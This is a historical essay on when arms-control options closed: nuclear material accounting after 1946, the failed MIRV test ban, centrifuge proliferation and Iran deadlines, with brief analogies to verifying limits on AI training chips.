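A signpost also has to give a clear signal. Although one of the limits is a number of Thames Barrier closures, the yearly count is too erratic to make a good signpost. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but more than ten times in only two other years since it opened in 1982. The Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase over the whole period. Average sea level is much less erratic, and the gauge at Southend clearly shows it rising faster than it did for most of the twentieth century.

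### Why the order of the questions matters

People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on how much rise a flood defence can withstand. An engineer who expects half a metre of sea-level rise by 2100 and one who expects two metres can both accept that a certain wall fails at 50 centimetres. If the forecast changes, they only have to recalculate when the sea will reach that level. *The timing of decreasing coastal flood protection due to sea-level rise*, by Hermans, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, takes the same approach to coasts in general, estimating when sea-level rise will exceed what each place's existing protection can handle. Other studies usually pick a future year and estimate how much more often extreme sea levels will occur by then.

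The climate calculation involves the same two questions, although its main result is a date. Aengenheyster and colleagues calculated that people could emit 424 billion tonnes of carbon after 2015 and still have a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given a range of 377 to 517 billion tonnes. Published dates differ much more than these carbon budgets. According to Aengenheyster and colleagues, the climate scientist Thomas Stocker calculated in 2013 that 2 °C would be out of reach after 2017 if emissions then fell by 5% a year. Their own last date to start adding 5 percentage points a year to the clean share of energy is 2045. Cutting 5% of remaining emissions each year leaves about twenty years' worth of emissions still to come, while adding 5 points a year to the clean share leaves about seven.

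Deciding what is tolerable still involves judgement. Officials chose the limit of fifty closures a year, and they could change it if they found a quicker way to maintain the gates. The 2 °C target is also a political choice, and even the baseline for measuring warming is debatable. Using the eighteenth century instead of the late nineteenth adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far. With the slower cuts and a 50% chance of success, that moves the last date for action on 1.5 °C from 2022 to 2016. But people can settle such questions without first agreeing on a forecast. The same would be true of a limit on AI training. Governments could agree on how many unmonitored chips the limit can withstand before they estimate when that many will exist.

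Both methods need a measured driving variable and a tested model of it. Climate scientists have records of carbon emissions, and Aengenheyster and colleagues checked their simple model against the full climate models under several emission scenarios. For the Thames, the Southend record goes back to 1911, but models of future sea level are less reliable, mainly because nobody knows how quickly the Antarctic ice sheet could break up. Forecasts with and without a rapid break-up are very similar until about 2050, then diverge sharply. In the fastest scenarios, a sea defence designed for half a metre of rise might last 10 years instead of 65. Since a large barrier takes about 30 years to plan and build, a replacement would come too late even if work on it began the day the first defence opened. Planners who take that possibility seriously have to build for a larger rise from the start, before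 they can learn from the gauges whether they need to.

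## Nuclear disarmament and the loss of a full count of bomb material, 1946 to 1955

The diplomats who tried to abolish nuclear weapons after the Second World War needed to know how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in the weapons, each country had made. Governments kept those amounts secret. Abolition would require every country to give up its whole stock, and other countries could confirm that it had done so only if they knew how large the stock had been. In 1946 this was a manageable problem, because the United States had about nine bombs and no other country had any. By the end of 1955, the American and Soviet governments had both acknowledged that inspectors could miss secret weapons.

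### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wanted a workable plan before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped". Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

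They first considered letting each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes while international inspectors checked that it made no bombs, but unanimously rejected the idea. Peaceful and military production involve mostly the same steps, so other countries would have to trust a government's word about how it intended to use the product. Inspectors would also have to know the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, and few able scientists would want the job. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

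Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out the dangerous activities itself. As the Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan, the Authority would own and control all uranium and thorium mining in the world and oversee nuclear research and production. Inspectors could then treat any national enrichment plant as a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants thought this feasible because a chain reaction requires uranium. Control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

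The plan suited a world with little bomb material. An authority that ran every mine and plant would have its own records of everything they produced. It would need others' records only for material that already existed, which in 1946 meant the records of one country's few plants. Every year of national production would add material that the Authority had never handled. American officials had less time than they thought. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, less than three and a half years later.

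The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, he called for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities. He also wanted violators punished, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. According to a telegram in the records of the State Department's Office of the Historian (1946), it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed, with controls to come afterwards.

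The two governments never agreed on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly while foreigners surveyed Soviet mines and factories, whereas Gromyko's would have required it to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

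### What the two sides said in 1955

For years afterwards the Soviet Union demanded an unconditional ban, and Western governments refused one without controls. Both sides built more bombs and tested hydrogen weapons. In September 1954 the Soviet government dropped its demand and agreed to negotiate on a British and French plan for disarmament in stages. A UN subcommittee of five countries took up the plan early in 1955. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, judged that by March the two sides potentially had more common ground than at any time since 1945.

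That same month the American delegation said that difficulties in "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials" cast doubt on whether any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons. But the United States had not yet given up on elimination. On 8 March it had joined its allies in proposing a programme that ended in a complete ban.

The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955 similarly admitted that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspection and secretly manufacturing atomic and hydrogen weapons, but did not mention past production. Clemens and Griffiths nevertheless took the passage as an acknowledgement that hidden stockpiles were possible. They also pointed out that it contradicted the proposal's call for complete nuclear disarmament on a two-year timetable. When Premier Nikolai Bulganin presented a revised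 version at the Geneva summit in July, he left the admission out.

On 26 May Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, presented a report to the National Security Council and advised that the United States "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons" as part of an arms control system (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955). Eisenhower agreed that a ban offered little chance of removing the danger. The recorded discussion was mostly about bombers, missiles and surprise attack, and did not mention past production. The Council only sent the report to government departments for study. The public change came on 6 September, when Stassen placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before the summit.

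The foreign ministers of the four main powers returned to the subject in November. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said that nobody knew of an effective system for controlling nuclear weapons. Molotov admitted the technical difficulties but argued that an agreement condemning the weapons would build confidence. In December, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), a Lebanese delegate told a UN committee that the five countries in the subcommittee now all agreed that science could not yet provide a means of control, but that this had changed little. The Soviet Union still wanted a ban before controls, and the West still refused.

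### Why a small error mattered

Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, explained at the November meeting why this ruled out abolition but not every kind of disarmament. A small error in a count of tanks or soldiers makes little difference, but with nuclear weapons a slight margin of error or deception could be decisive.

Suppose a country has made 50 tonnes of plutonium, about half of what the United States eventually made, and inspectors can confirm the total to within 1%. The uncertainty is 500 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials around the world, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, meaning roughly what a country would need for one bomb. The country could therefore hold back enough for about 62 bombs without its accounts looking wrong. In general, if a country has made a stock S, inspectors can measure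 it to within a fraction ε, and one bomb takes an amount q, the number of bombs they could miss is

$$n = \frac{\varepsilon S}{q}$$

An error of 1% would be very good for a Cold War plutonium producer. Plutonium sticks to pipes and leaves with the waste, and operators often estimated a reactor's output instead of measuring it. Using the country's own records, the US Department of Energy reported in 1996 that the United States had acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium and could not account for 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5%. Most of the gap was probably measurement error, but it amounts to 350 significant quantities.

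The formula also gives a rough date for the point of no return. Suppose neither government would give up its last weapons if the other might be hiding ten, and that inspectors could reconstruct past production to within 5%. Abolition then fails once either country has made enough material for 200 bombs. The table uses the number of weapons as a stand-in for the amount of material. The American numbers come from declassified records and the Soviet numbers from later outside estimates.

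| Year | US weapons | 5% of US weapons | Soviet weapons | 5% of Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | less than 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 15 | 5 | less than 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 121 | 200 | 10 |

On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could no longer have been sure of American disarmament by about 1950, and the United States could no longer have been sure of Soviet disarmament by 1955. If inspectors could have achieved 1%, those dates would have been about 1953 and the late 1950s.

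Neither government could have made this calculation at the time, because each knew only its own stock. They did know that the decisive quantity was moving in the wrong direction. A French delegate had warned the UN Disarmament Commission in 1952 that the danger was increasing rapidly. But the size of that quantity was a military secret, so this case partly supports Barnett's claim that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return.

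The number of hidden bombs that a government can tolerate depends on how many it has itself. Stassen told the Council that the United States would keep its large arsenal during the first phase of his plan, so it would not be particularly worried if the Soviet Union smuggled a few bombs to China. An error that rules out abolition can therefore be harmless under an agreement that leaves both sides with thousands of weapons. (AI chips that a country had hidden before monitoring began would be a comparable residue.)

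### Aims that needed no full count

Most of the proposals that replaced abolition concerned things inspectors could see or things that had not happened yet. Stassen wanted to stop further development of bombers and missiles. He also wanted countries to announce flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance, so that an unannounced movement would warn of an attack. At Geneva, Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. Bulganin proposed observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The Soviet government objected that Open Skies left out American bases abroad and that the photographs could help someone plan a surprise attack.

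The Soviet proposal of May 1955 also included a ban on nuclear tests, which no great power had proposed before. Instruments in other countries can detect a large explosion in the air, so checking a ban on such tests doesn't require knowing how much bomb material a country has. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground.

A halt to the production of bomb material came closer to solving the counting problem, because it would at least stop the stock from growing. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, describes how Eisenhower took up the idea in September 1956, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would mean revising all the country's war plans. In January 1957 the United States proposed that inspectors first bring new production under control, after which countries could establish how much they had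 made in the past and begin to reduce their stocks. An American official argued for doing this before Soviet production reached a "dangerous peak".

A halt would also have preserved the American lead. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957), Stassen reported that the Russians worried that the United States could keep making weapons from the material it already had. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin later asked why his country should accept a halt when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. According to Burr, the Soviet Union rejected the idea until it had caught up. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and announced in 1992 that it would make no more bomb material of any kind.

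### Recovering a lost count

In the 1990s, inspectors verified the disarmament of South Africa, which had made its bomb material in secret. The country had built six bombs from highly enriched uranium and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the country's declared stock with its enrichment plant's operating records, including how much uranium had gone in and how much depleted uranium had come out. The figures did not match at first, but after more work the agency concluded that they were consistent, given the normal uncertainties in such data.

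South Africa's small stock made a full count much easier. Six or seven bombs of the South African type would need roughly 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An error of 5% would be 20 kilograms, less than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The government had also given up its bombs by choice, kept the plant's records and let inspectors go where they asked. South Africa's case shows that a full count is sometimes possible after secret production, but it is weak evidence that one would be possible in a country with tens of tonnes of material.

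Physical evidence can make up for some missing or false records. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter described methods he called nuclear archaeology. In a reactor with a graphite core, the neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also alter traces of other elements in the graphite, such as boron. Researchers can measure these changes and estimate, to within a few per cent, how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. In North Korea in 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples showing that the country had separated plutonium several times, although it had declared doing so only once. They could not establish how much it had made, partly because the government refused to let them into two suspected waste sites.

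A 3% error is less than half a bomb's worth for a reactor that has made 100 kilograms of plutonium, but 1.5 tonnes, or almost 190 bombs' worth, for a country that has made 50 tonnes. The evidence also disappears when governments demolish old reactors. A full count can therefore be restored for a small programme whose government cooperates, but no known method comes close to restoring one for the United States and Russia.

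### Whether politics closed the option first

At the UN in December 1955, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine called the impossibility of control a Western "pretext" for refusing disarmament. He said the difficulties were old, and that Western governments had started using them as a reason to refuse only after the Soviet Union had made agreement possible. He was not neutral, but an American record supports part of the charge. In a private conversation over dinner, recorded in the files of the Office of the Historian, Stassen said his group had become convinced that substantial disarmament would not be in the American interest, because the Soviet Union could rearm faster. The official dining with him replied that the United States could not go on much longer pretending to favour reductions while "using various excuses to avoid and postpone the issue".

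Soviet leaders were no readier for what abolition would have required. Their May 1955 proposal argued that countries distrusted one another too much to open their industry to foreign inspectors, and without such access nobody could have reconstructed past production.

Politics therefore blocked abolition in 1946, before there was much material to count, and was still blocking it in 1955. But the Yugoslav delegate was probably right that technical difficulty and distrust were insurmountable only in combination. The less complete the count, the more governments have to trust each other to disarm. While the distrust lasted, the factories kept running, and every year of production increased the trust that abolition would later need. In October 1986, at Reykjavik, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Their countries had about 63,000 by then, so a count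 that missed 1% would have missed more than 600 weapons.

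## The failure to ban missiles with several warheads

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground needed no inspectors, and a few years later some American officials hoped to stop a new kind of missile in the same way. The new missile could send several warheads to widely separated targets. Each of these warheads is called a MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle. A small powered stage at the top of the missile changes course in space and releases the warheads one at a time. The warheads on earlier multiple-warhead missiles all fell around one target.

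Foreign radars and satellites could observe a flight test, but they could not count the warheads under the nose cone of a missile in its silo. Many people therefore thought a ban had to come before the tests ended. The United States began testing in 1968 and finished in 1970 without a ban in place.

### How one missile could threaten several

American engineers first put several warheads on a missile to get past Soviet missile defences. Herbert York, a physicist who had once run research at the Pentagon, told senators that the Soviet Union had about 70 interceptors around Moscow and that the American response would add around 5,000 warheads (York, 1970, *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control*).

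He was more worried that the warheads could destroy missiles in their silos. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo from anywhere within a distance R, its chance of success is roughly

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

R grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so tripling the accuracy has about the same effect as multiplying the power by 25. York calculated that a 200-kiloton warhead with a CEP of an eighth of a nautical mile would have a 95% chance of destroying a typical silo. With a CEP of a quarter of a mile, the usual public figure for American missiles in 1970, the formula gives a chance of about 53%.

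If every missile has one warhead, an attacker gains nothing even with the more accurate weapon, because 100 missiles destroy about 95 enemy missiles. With three warheads each, the same 100 missiles could destroy about 285. Both sides would then have a reason in a crisis to fire first, or to launch as soon as their computers indicated an attack.

### Tests that a rival could watch

Shortly before the first test, an assistant secretary of defense recommended waiting, arguing in the Department of Defense's *MIRV Testing* that once the tests had taken place, only very intrusive inspections could support a ban. Postponing full tests to the end of 1968 would cost the Air Force $5–10 million and the Navy nothing, and would not delay deployment by either service. Keeping the option of a ban open would therefore have cost at most a thousandth as much as the whole programme, which was estimated at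 $10 billion to $20 billion. The Pentagon's research office objected that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position after testing. The first test took place on 16 August 1968.

Officials disagreed about how well they could monitor a test ban. In July 1969 a government panel reported on what the ban would have to cover. According to Perez, in *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*, it should include every test of multiple or manoeuvring warheads and of any device for releasing them. Monitoring would be easier if both countries also tested only on agreed ranges and announced the times beforehand. Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed a ban. In *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems* (1969), he accepted that the United States could detect full-range tests of the kind it had already seen, but he was less confident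 about detecting other methods, such as releasing only one warhead from a missile built for several.

In October 1969 a congressional subcommittee examined what its members called the "point of no return" on MIRVs. They explained in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) that once one side had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them, the other would have to assume that its rival was deploying them. They found no firm evidence that either side had reached that point, but thought very little time remained.

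In December 1970, a committee of presidential advisers led by John McCloy still saw a chance for a ban. It wrote to President Nixon that the United States could adequately monitor a ban on flight tests, and had already told him that on-site inspections would add little. The committee thought recent Soviet tests looked like the start of a MIRV programme, so it wanted an agreement within weeks or months. Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger (1970), replied that he doubted the Soviet Union was seriously interested.

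These officials and advisers had different closing conditions in mind, and so different dates:

| Source of the estimate | What would close the option | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense memorandum, 1968 | The first full flight tests | August 1968 |
| Wheeler, August 1969 | A Soviet belief that American tests had proved the technology | Possibly past already |
| House Committee on Foreign Affairs, October 1969 | Enough tests for either side to rely on the weapon | Around June 1970, when American tests were due to end |
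| McCloy's committee, December 1970 | More accurate Soviet warheads | Early 1971 |

This case counts against Barnett's claim that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. Officials knew that testing would end the chance of a ban, and they could count the tests. The Air Force had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs by June 1969 and planned 21 more flights over the following year. Nobody knew exactly how many tests were too many, but estimates of when the point of no return came span only about two and a half years.

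The lead time was a bigger difficulty. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and took 30 months to reach an agreement. Negotiations for a ban that took as long would have had to begin in December 1967 to finish by June 1970. A moratorium, in which both countries stopped testing while they negotiated, could have been much quicker. By the summer of 1969, 113 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored resolutions calling for one.

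### Proposals made to be refused

Raymond Garthoff, who later worked on SALT, believed that President Johnson would have been prepared to propose banning both MIRVs and missile defences (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Johnson had invited the Soviet Union to talks on strategic weapons in January 1967, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, just as the talks were about to start.

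In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on missiles with several warheads (MIRVs), but Kissinger advised against it. Gerard Smith, who headed the government's arms control agency, wanted both countries to "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no missile defences. According to Kieninger, Nixon forbade Smith to propose this to the Soviet delegation. When the American and Soviet delegations first met, in November 1969, neither raised the subject.

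On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend deployment of strategic weapons. Later that month American negotiators proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, with on-site inspections. The Soviet delegation proposed banning production and deployment, but not testing, without inspections. Each government offered to give up what it needed least. The United States had nearly finished its tests and could have gone on stockpiling the weapons, while the Soviet Union still had its tests to do.

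American officials later blamed the Soviet counterproposal, pointing out in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) that they had wanted to ban the activities that were easiest to verify. Production is indeed hard to observe from abroad. According to a National Reconnaissance Office history, the United States had insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks since 1946, and the Soviet Union had usually refused. But McCloy's committee thought inspections would be of very doubtful value for checking a MIRV ban. Kieninger concludes from White House records that Nixon and Kissinger added the demand for inspections because they knew Moscow would reject it, and they wanted a proposal that would satisfy Congress without stopping the programme.

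The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, understood it the same way. In his memoirs, quoted in Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), he recalls Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that Washington mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action, and that verification problems were not decisive. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, later wrote that MIRVs were the only affordable response Congress would have accepted.

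It is also unclear whether Moscow would have agreed to a serious offer. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept a ban and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree to it.

The Air Force deployed its first missile with MIRVs on 19 August 1970, according to Atomic Archive's chronology. From then on, Soviet observers could not have confirmed American compliance by watching for tests. Kieninger dates the first Soviet MIRV tests to the summer of 1973, well after McCloy's committee thought they had begun, so American observers could have confirmed Soviet compliance this way for longer. But a ban needed the confidence of both governments, so the relevant date was August 1970.

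The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union developed MIRVs. In May 1973 he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly refused. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In November 1974 the two countries agreed in outline to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

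That December, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications "more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". In 1979 he said that both countries would have been better off without the weapons. Krepon doubts the problem was a lack of thought, because in July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum explaining that Soviet MIRVs would put American land-based missiles at risk.

### Whether it was too late

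South Asian Voices' *Review of “The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting”* draws the usual lesson that it is nearly impossible to ban MIRVs once countries have fully tested and deployed them. But in a 1977 paper, William Potter called it a myth that the time for a verifiable ban had passed. Later agreements support his view that a ban could be verified, but not his view of how easily governments would accept one.

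Watching for tests remained useful after the first ones. Militaries normally keep testing a missile after they deploy it, and they need tests to make it more accurate. McCloy's committee had argued that, if the Soviet Union stopped testing before its warheads became more accurate than those it already had, the United States could still be reasonably sure that it was not secretly deploying an accurate MIRV. By the formula above, the lack of an accurate Soviet MIRV would have removed much of the danger to American silos. The committee's argument was weaker by 1977, when both countries had tested their weapons extensively.

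Governments could also count missiles by type. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Satellites could count the silos, so nobody had to look inside. The rule was crude, because a country that put a single warhead on such a missile got no credit for it. The United States never ratified the treaty, but START I, which it signed with the Soviet Union in 1991, used a similar method, assigning each type of missile a number of warheads.

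START I also let inspectors check those numbers. They could choose a missile at a base, and their hosts had to show them that it carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to it, though the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. In 1969 the House subcommittee had thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly oppose this kind of inspection. The New START treaty of 2010 went further and counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

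Unlike the count of bomb material, the count of warheads depends only on what is on the missile today. Inspectors could therefore establish it once a government agreed to open its missiles, even if the other side had been unable to see inside for years.

The point of no return around 1970 therefore applied to a ban that relied on watching tests. That method was cheap because the radars and satellites were already in place. The later method required foreign inspectors at missile bases, and it became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in the 1980s. By then each country had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. (Plans to verify an AI agreement by inspecting data centres would likewise depend on access that governments may refuse for years.)

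### From three warheads to one, and possibly back

In January 1993, George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The Russian parliament approved it only in 2000, on condition that the United States stayed in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

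The United States nevertheless reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014. Russia kept several warheads on many of its land-based missiles, and both countries kept multiple-warhead missiles on submarines. The American change would be fairly easy to undo. The Minuteman III can carry three warheads, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, so the 400 or so missiles now deployed could in principle carry about 1,200. The Air Force says it is ready to add warheads if ordered, but TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that some missiles would need new parts and that the time and cost are unclear.

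The inspections have also ended. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Russia later offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired, without verification, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Washington apparently did not reply in time. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits and no negotiations on new ones, as the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) noted that month. American and Russian inspectors still know how to count the warheads on each other's missiles, but neither country has to let them in. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea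 Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

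## Uranium centrifuges and the deadlines set for Iran

A government cannot take back knowledge it has published, whereas inspectors could count warheads again once governments let them onto missile bases. To make bomb fuel from natural uranium, a country has to enrich it, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to about 90%. In the 1950s only a few rich countries could do this, and the United States hoped to keep it that way by controlling the technology. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, made enrichment much easier to copy. Iran built thousands of centrifuges, and since 1992 Israeli and American leaders have given dates after which it would be too late to stop Iran from getting a bomb.

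### A secret kept too late

The first enrichment plants used a process called gaseous diffusion and needed hundreds or even thousands of megawatts of electricity. In February 1960 the contractor Union Carbide told the US Atomic Energy Commission that a small centrifuge plant would need only about four. It would also fit in a modest building and be hard to detect. Union Carbide's estimates appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). An industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb material in about 5 years, a country such as Brazil in 6.5, and one such as Egypt in 8 if it had outside help. (Algorithmic progress has had a similar effect on AI training.)

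According to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), the United States had already blocked one sale in 1954, when the occupation authorities refused to let a West German firm sell three centrifuges to Brazil. In 1960 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, and the secretary of state, Christian Herter, asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify their centrifuge research. McCone doubted that secrecy would work but thought it "worth trying". The four governments reached an informal agreement by early 1961. News of the talks leaked, and a front-page story in the *New York Times* made the centrifuge better known.

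By then the Commission had published most of what a beginner needed. The Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war, described it to American officials in 1957. The Commission hired him to rebuild it at the University of Virginia, then released his reports between 1958 and 1960. The secrecy agreement took about a year to negotiate, so officials would have had to begin around 1957 to finish before the reports came out. They had Zippe's account by then, but they did not recognise the danger until about the end of 1959.

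Keeping later improvements secret could still delay other countries by two or three years, according to estimates Union Carbide made in 1964. An industrial country would need eight years if it knew nothing of American advances and five if it did. A country at Brazil's level would need about nine and seven. Theft could cancel this delay. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge designs for Pakistan, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

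### Able to build a centrifuge, unable to build a bomb

The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, thinks export controls can no longer stop a country that wants centrifuges. Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, published the same year, he counted 20 countries that had acquired centrifuges. Seventeen started with small, simple machines, and fourteen reached, without foreign assistance, a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one or two years.

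Kemp thinks Khan's theft probably slowed Pakistan down, because the stolen drawings were incomplete and showed a machine that was very hard to make. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said the technical barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

Projects to build a nuclear weapon, by contrast, became slower and less successful even as the technology became easier. Every country that launched a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. One explanation is that political leaders in the later projects interfered with their scientists' work.

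Kemp partly agrees. He thinks poor organisation held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that export controls can make such problems worse. Most countries that could have built a bomb also chose not to. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, emphasised that choice. He wrote in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that only nine states had come under suspicion of secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that most of them gave up well short of a weapon.

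Kemp counted countries that could make centrifuges, while the other count covers countries that tried to finish a bomb. If Kemp is right, the point of no return for preventing the spread of basic centrifuges came by the 1980s, but governments could still slow a programme down or persuade a country to stop. Iran began its programme in the mid-1980s, bought designs from Khan's network, and announced its first successful enrichment in April 2006, about 20 years after it started. Union Carbide had estimated that a country like Brazil could produce bomb material in a third of that time.

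### The deadlines since 1992

Cole (2012) summarises the *Christian Science Monitor*'s list of early warnings about an Iranian bomb. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of the Israeli parliament, said Iran was three to five years from having one. The foreign minister, Shimon Peres, expected a warhead by 1999. The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran’s Nuclear Clock Is Reset* reports that in 1992 the director of the CIA, Robert Gates, also said Iran's programme could be a serious problem in three to five years. A Republican task force in Congress was 98% certain that Iran already had nearly all the parts for two or three weapons.

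The table includes later statements about when it would be too late, whether or not the speaker used the words "point of no return".

| Statement | Date forecast | What would have happened by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu, 1992 | 1995–97 | Iran has a nuclear weapon | No weapon |
| Peres, 1992 | 1999 | Iran has a nuclear warhead | No warhead |
| US and Israeli officials, 1995 | 2000 | Iran has a bomb | No bomb |
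| Meir Dagan, head of the Mossad, January 2005 | End of 2005 | Iran can enrich uranium | Iran announced success in April 2006 |
| Ehud Barak, defence minister, November 2011 | About August 2012 | Iran's sites are too well protected to attack | Barak moved the date to 2013; Israel did not attack until 2025 |
| Netanyahu, September 2012 | Spring or summer 2013 | Iran has enough medium-enriched uranium for a first bomb | Iran stayed below that amount and accepted interim limits in November 2013 |
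| Israeli government, June 2025 | Already passed | Iran is close to building a weapon | Israel and the United States bombed Iran; no known weapon by December 2026 |

Unlike the forecasts of the 1990s, which were about a finished bomb, Dagan's was about mastering uranium enrichment, on the view that a country able to do this would no longer need outside help. He was wrong by only a few months. But Iran's success in 2006 was not a point of no return for diplomacy, because in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment.

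Once Iran could enrich uranium, Israeli leaders shifted their focus to how well it could protect its sites and how much material it had. Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations in 2012 and gave a deadline. Al Jazeera's *The history of Netanyahu's rhetoric on Iran's nuclear ambitions* recalls him saying that Iran would complete the medium stage of enrichment "by next spring, at most by next summer".

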